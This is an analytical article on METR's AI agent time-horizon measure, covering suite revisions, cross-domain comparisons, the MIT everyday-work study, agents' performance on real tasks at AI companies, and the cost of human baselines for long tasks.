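Kwa still stands by the long-run trend, in which the horizon doubles every six to seven months, and by the forecast based on it that agents would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in 2030. Recent agents are ahead of that schedule. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would reach 167 hours in about April 2028 if it doubled every seven months, or in May 2027 if it doubled every four. METR could not confirm either date with tasks that take people at most 30 hours.

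## Do time horizons carry over to other tasks?

A time horizon from METR's suite can predict an agent's success on other tasks only if the time humans take on those tasks also predicts its success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the METR paper that introduced the measure, reported that human time strongly predicted success on METR's own software and reasoning tasks. It also reported that the same models could not reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as a remote executive assistant's. Many people still apply METR's time-horizon chart more widely. *Against the METR graph*, an article in Transformer, describes posts that use the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

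Such predictions can go wrong in three ways. Long tasks may be hardly any harder for agents than short ones, which makes the curve of success rate against task length too flat for a useful horizon. The curve may be steep enough but cross 50% at a very different task length. Or horizons may grow at a different rate.

### What happened when METR changed its suite

Adding more tasks of the same kind is a mild test of whether time horizons carry over, yet it changed the estimates a good deal. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 and revised another 53, mostly because they were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The suite grew from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models.

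| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Time horizon estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so progress looked faster. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the period since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for the period since 2024. It stayed at 196 days for the whole period since 2019, but METR had kept the old estimates for the earliest models.

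At the same time, METR moved its tests to different software, which could have caused some of the changes. On the old tasks, the move alone changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon from 122 minutes to 164 and o3's from 94 to 78. On the new suite, the time horizons of three models each differed by no more than three minutes between the two systems. METR attributes most of the changes to the tasks and to chance. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

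The drop for GPT-4 may mean very little. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so a small change in success on those tasks moves the horizon a lot. GPT-5's horizon is well above that range. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, a 55% longer horizon means its chance of success on a 138-minute task rose from 50% to about 59%. Two thirds of the tasks in the new suite came from the old one, and METR chose both sets from the same field. A suite built by someone else for another kind of work could easily shift the level of the horizon much further.

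### The update of November 2026

METR soon needed longer tasks. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), most of its tasks took contractors eight hours or less, and the best models could already complete many of them. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was solving some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Understanding AI reported that David Rein had warned on Twitter that METR's time-horizon estimate for the model was very noisy.

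On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published time horizons based on tasks with much longer estimated human completion times. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the main results from The Information: recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

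These figures fit the earlier ones, since a horizon of 12 hours in February that doubles every 3.6 months reaches 40 hours around August. But agents improved faster than Cotra had forecast, even though she had allowed for somewhat faster growth than the long-run trend. In January 2026, she expected the longest horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours and gave it a one-in-five chance of exceeding 40 hours, roughly the level that the best agents had reached by November.

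The new result is less certain than a smooth trend would make it seem, because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. If the estimates for the longest tasks were twice the true times, the one-week horizon would really be 20 hours, and it would have doubled less than once since February.

### Maths, screens, cars and videos

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared horizons across several fields. It fitted the same curve to published results on nine benchmarks, with a correction for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. For some benchmarks, METR had only an overall percentage, which isn't enough to determine both the curve's slope and its level. It therefore assumed its own average slope of 0.6 and looked for the horizon that would produce the published score.

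The human times also came from a mix of methods, and any one of these horizons could be far off. For OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate a computer from images of the screen, METR divided the lengths of human demonstrations by the human success rate of 72%, so a ten-minute demonstration counted as about 14 minutes. For a mathematics competition with 15 questions in three hours, Thomas Kwa estimated how long a contestant should spend on each question.

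Time horizons on science questions, mathematics contests, competitive programming and METR's own suite were roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer or a website were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled much more slowly, about every 20 months. METR saw no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential.

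At four months per doubling, a fiftyfold gap (5.6 doublings) puts computer use about two years behind software. Newer results are compatible with such a gap but don't establish its size. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 completed 24% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks under 45 minutes, so its 50% horizon on that benchmark must be much shorter than 45 minutes. Two years earlier, GPT-4o had a software horizon of 5 to 10 minutes. However, OSWorld 2.0 uses all-or-nothing scoring, which is harsher than the scoring in many software tests.

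One weak skill can make all the horizons in a field short. The OSWorld paper attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Suppose a person clicks every six seconds and an agent hits the right spot 90% of the time, with any miss ruining the task. The agent has an even chance of making about seven clicks without a miss, which is 40 seconds of human work. Raising its accuracy to 99% extends this to 69 clicks, or about seven minutes, so its horizon grows tenfold without any improvement in planning or knowledge. METR doubts that inaccurate clicking fully explains the short horizons, because agents also did badly on WebArena, where they can read the structure of a web page as text.

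Some differences between fields also come from how agents are tested. Public leaderboards mix scaffolds of varying quality, and token budgets differ too. AISI found that a larger token limit raised a cybersecurity horizon from 2 hours to 14.

### When longer tasks are not harder

METR could not give a meaningful horizon for videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that slow decline continued, its accuracy would fall to 50% only for videos more than 1,000 minutes long.

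Perhaps most of each long video was irrelevant to the question. METR checked this with CG-Bench, a set of 3,000 questions that marks the parts of the video needed for each answer. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered GPT-4o-mini's success by only 0.9 percentage points, and the data were consistent with no effect. METR's explanation is that a longer video doesn't add steps to the task, because the question stays about the same length. A person can also skip ahead in a video, so video length is a poor measure of how long the task takes even a person.

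Similarly, OpenAI's o1 did not do significantly worse on the more expensive jobs in SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs with the fees that clients paid for them. This surprised METR, because one might expect a $5,000 job to be harder than a $50 one, and the jobs seemed similar to the tasks in its own suite.

METR therefore left a benchmark out of its main comparison if more than half of the models on it had a slope below 0.25, because it considered human time too weak a predictor there. At a slope of 0.25, doubling the length of a task raises the odds of failure by 28%. At METR's usual 0.6, it raises them by 82%. Where human time predicts little, METR recommends reporting the percentage of tasks completed, or measuring how much faster people work with the agent.

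The slope can also disappear as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the time humans took predicted the results of an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, fairly well. But the best models did almost as well on questions that took humans a long time as on quick ones, so there was no clear slope from which to estimate their horizons.

### Thousands of tasks from ordinary jobs

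The most serious challenge to the slope comes from a study of everyday work, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026). It examines whether AI overtakes people suddenly on tasks of a certain length or improves gradually on tasks of every length. A steep curve implies sudden change, because models go from nearly always failing at tasks of a given length to nearly always succeeding within a short time as the horizon passes that length.

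The researchers, from MIT FutureTech, started with O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. They had GPT-4 select tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time. For 6,648 of these tasks, they collected up to two written examples each, 12,078 in all, and had five of 41 models respond to each example. People with experience of the job then gave the responses more than 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9 and stated how long the task takes. A 7 means a manager would accept the work without edits, an 8 means it matches the work of an average worker, and a 9 means it is better.

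For ratings of 7 or more, the fitted curve was

logit p = 1.02 − 0.27 log₁₀ t

with t apparently in minutes. A task that takes ten times as long lowers the chance of success by only 6.6 percentage points, starting from the average of 60%. Per doubling, the slope is 0.08, a third of METR's minimum. METR would probably have excluded this data set from its own comparison.

Calculating 50% horizons for the average model from the published curves shows that these horizons mean little when the slope is this flat.

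| Standard | Average success | Slope per tenfold increase | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable without edits | 60% | −0.27 | about 100 hours |
| At least as good as an average worker | 50% | −0.26 | about 2.6 hours |
| Better than an average worker | 27% | −0.21 | about a fifth of a second |

The growth of the horizon is just as misleading. Among the best models from mid-2024 to autumn 2025, the task length at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, slightly faster than on METR's new suite since 2024. But the odds of success on a task of fixed length rose only about 1.4-fold over a year, whereas METR's doubling time and slope imply about a twelvefold rise. Success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer, so a small rise in success moves the 50% point a long way. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates, which rose from about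 60% to over 70% on tasks of an hour and a half.

They also examined why their slope was so much flatter than METR's. Refitting METR's data with their own method gave a slope of −1.08 per tenfold increase in task time, four times as steep as theirs. (METR's usual 0.6 per doubling equals about −2.0. The difference between −1.08 and −2.0 may arise because fitting one curve to models of very different ability flattens it.) Leaving out METR's shortest tasks changed the −1.08 only to −0.99. Random errors in the reported task times could also flatten a curve, but the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the gap between their slope and METR's. The curves for individual models were mostly as flat as the combined one.

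The subject of the work doesn't explain it either. In the "Computer and Mathematical" group of occupations, the slope was −0.29, close to the overall slope. In about half the occupational groups, the data showed no reliable link between human time and success.

Mertens and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that METR's tasks have more definite answers, but the format of their own tasks may matter at least as much. Each prompt contained all the information the model needed, and answers were limited to 700 words. If a report takes an employee two days, mostly spent finding figures and waiting for colleagues, a model given the figures only has to write a page or so. The two days then mostly measure work the model never had to do. Most answers were well below the word limit, as one would expect if the long tasks had become short ones. The study is strong evidence that the time a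 person needs for a task predicts little about a model's written answers to self-contained requests, but much weaker evidence about agents that have to do the whole job, including finding the figures.

### Can hours measure difficulty?

Copying 300 addresses into a form can take a person as long as finding one mistake in an undocumented program, but for different reasons. For an agent, these two tasks may differ in difficulty more than a one-hour and a four-hour version of either. Critics of the time horizon therefore argue that difficulty has several dimensions, and that an average in hours depends on the mix of them in the evaluator's tasks.

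The related criticism that METR's tasks are too tidy concerns one of these dimensions. Real work often has unclear goals, changing circumstances, mistakes that nobody can undo and other people who want different things. A simple extension of METR's formula gives such features a score m:

logit p = a − b log₂ t − c m

Here c measures how much each point of messiness lowers the agent's performance. The 50% horizon for tasks with a score of m is 2^((a − cm)/b), so each extra point divides it by 2^(c/b). With b = 0.6 and c = 0.3, one point shortens the horizon by a factor of 1.4 and six points shorten it by a factor of 8.

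If newer agents have a higher a but the same c, both horizons grow at the same rate, and METR's trend also holds for messy work, but with a delay. If training improves agents mainly on tidy tasks, c rises and the gap between the horizons widens.

Kwa and colleagues (2025) tested this by rating the longer tasks on 16 features of messiness. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of similar length, but their success improved at a similar rate on both, so c in the formula was positive and roughly constant. This result is METR's best reply to the criticism, since it supports using the trend even if the horizons overstate what agents can do in real work. However, no task in the suite scored above 8 out of 16, so the test did not cover the kind of work the critics have in mind. Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper, for example, would score at least 9.

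METR has never claimed that its tasks are typical of real work. In the July 2025 comparison, it expected every benchmark to be easier than real work in the same field, because evaluators need tasks that are cheap to run and score, and companies can easily train models on such tasks. It did not know whether the gap was a constant factor or a difference in growth rate. It also suspected that people tend to build benchmarks in areas where progress is about to be fast. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, hardly appear in any of the benchmarks.

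The November 2026 update went further by using open-ended tasks. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI designed in these tasks useful. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised claims about AI, welcomed the change and was not surprised by the poor results, according to Newsroom America. He thought a fuller understanding would take much more work.

### Delegated work at AI companies

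Some AI companies have begun to report how well agents do on tasks from their own staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents affect the company's research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents working without human help completed 46% of the research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. A single time horizon for AI research would hide this difference.

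In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and author Ramez Naam (2026) calculates that 80% horizons based on METR's data are 33 times as long as those for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Faisal reports that the real-work horizons are about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google.

With a slope of 0.6, a factor of 33 means that an agent with a 95% chance of completing a task on METR's curve would have about a 48% chance in real work. The prediction doesn't fail completely, but the difference is very large for anyone who has to rely on the result.

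One weakness of this comparison is that Naam estimated the models' horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, rather than using horizons measured by METR. Another is that 80% horizons are very sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete, for example because the agent lacks access to a necessary file. If 15% of the delegated tasks were like this, the agent would need to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. These impossible tasks would shorten its 80% horizon by a factor of five, but its 50% horizon by a factor of only 1.5.

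Comparing 50% horizons is therefore better. If OpenAI's 46% and Naam's 16 minutes describe the same agents, the curve through those two points has a slope of about 0.45 and crosses 50% at a little over two hours. On METR's tasks, comparable models reach about a working week, which is nearly 20 times as long, but METR's slope of 0.6 is not much steeper. In OpenAI's research work, unlike in the MIT survey, longer tasks seem clearly harder for agents.

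It is less certain whether the gap is growing. Naam finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend suggests. But four months is a short period, and employees probably hand over more difficult work as they come to trust the agents, which would hide some of the progress. A shortage of tokens probably doesn't explain the low success rates, at least for the heaviest users. Udinmwen reports that some researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents.

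Epoch AI found a similar gap on a small scale. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### What a week-long baseline costs

Longer and messier tasks would address many of these objections, but someone would have to measure how long people take to do them. The baselines for the 2025 paper took 2,529 hours and covered more than 800 attempts at mostly short tasks. The same number of hours would cover 63 attempts at tasks that take a working week, or 15 at tasks that take a month. With four attempts per task, that would be enough for about 16 week-long tasks or fewer than four month-long ones. At $150 an hour, four attempts at a single month-long task would cost about $100,000, and some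 of those attempts would fail.

Human baselines for long tasks are slow as well as expensive. Skilled people rarely have a free month, and the wait makes the results less useful. If evaluators spend two months on baselines while horizons double every 3.6 months, the best agents' horizon grows by nearly half before the first evaluation. Agents may also be able to do the task by then, so evaluators have to prevent participants from using them. METR ran into this problem when developers declined to work without AI.

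METR has already moved away from timing people on long tasks. When the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31 in January 2026, the number with measured human times fell from six to five. The November update relies mainly on estimates, which are much cheaper. In METR's earlier data, a single estimate was only slightly less accurate than a single timed attempt, but METR could check this only on tasks that people had also completed, so nobody knows whether estimators are equally good at judging a month of work.

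Records of real projects, where they exist, can help show how long work takes people. METR used interviews and code histories to estimate how much time people had spent on each improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun, and OpenAI's data come from work that its staff needed done anyway. Such records cover a person's usual work, including interruptions and help from colleagues, so the hours are not equivalent to those of a contractor working alone on an unfamiliar task.

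Evaluators can also estimate difficulty from the results of many agents, as Nguyen and Fithian did. They can then tell that one task is harder than another without timing anybody. To express the difference in hours, they still need to know how long people took to complete some long tasks.
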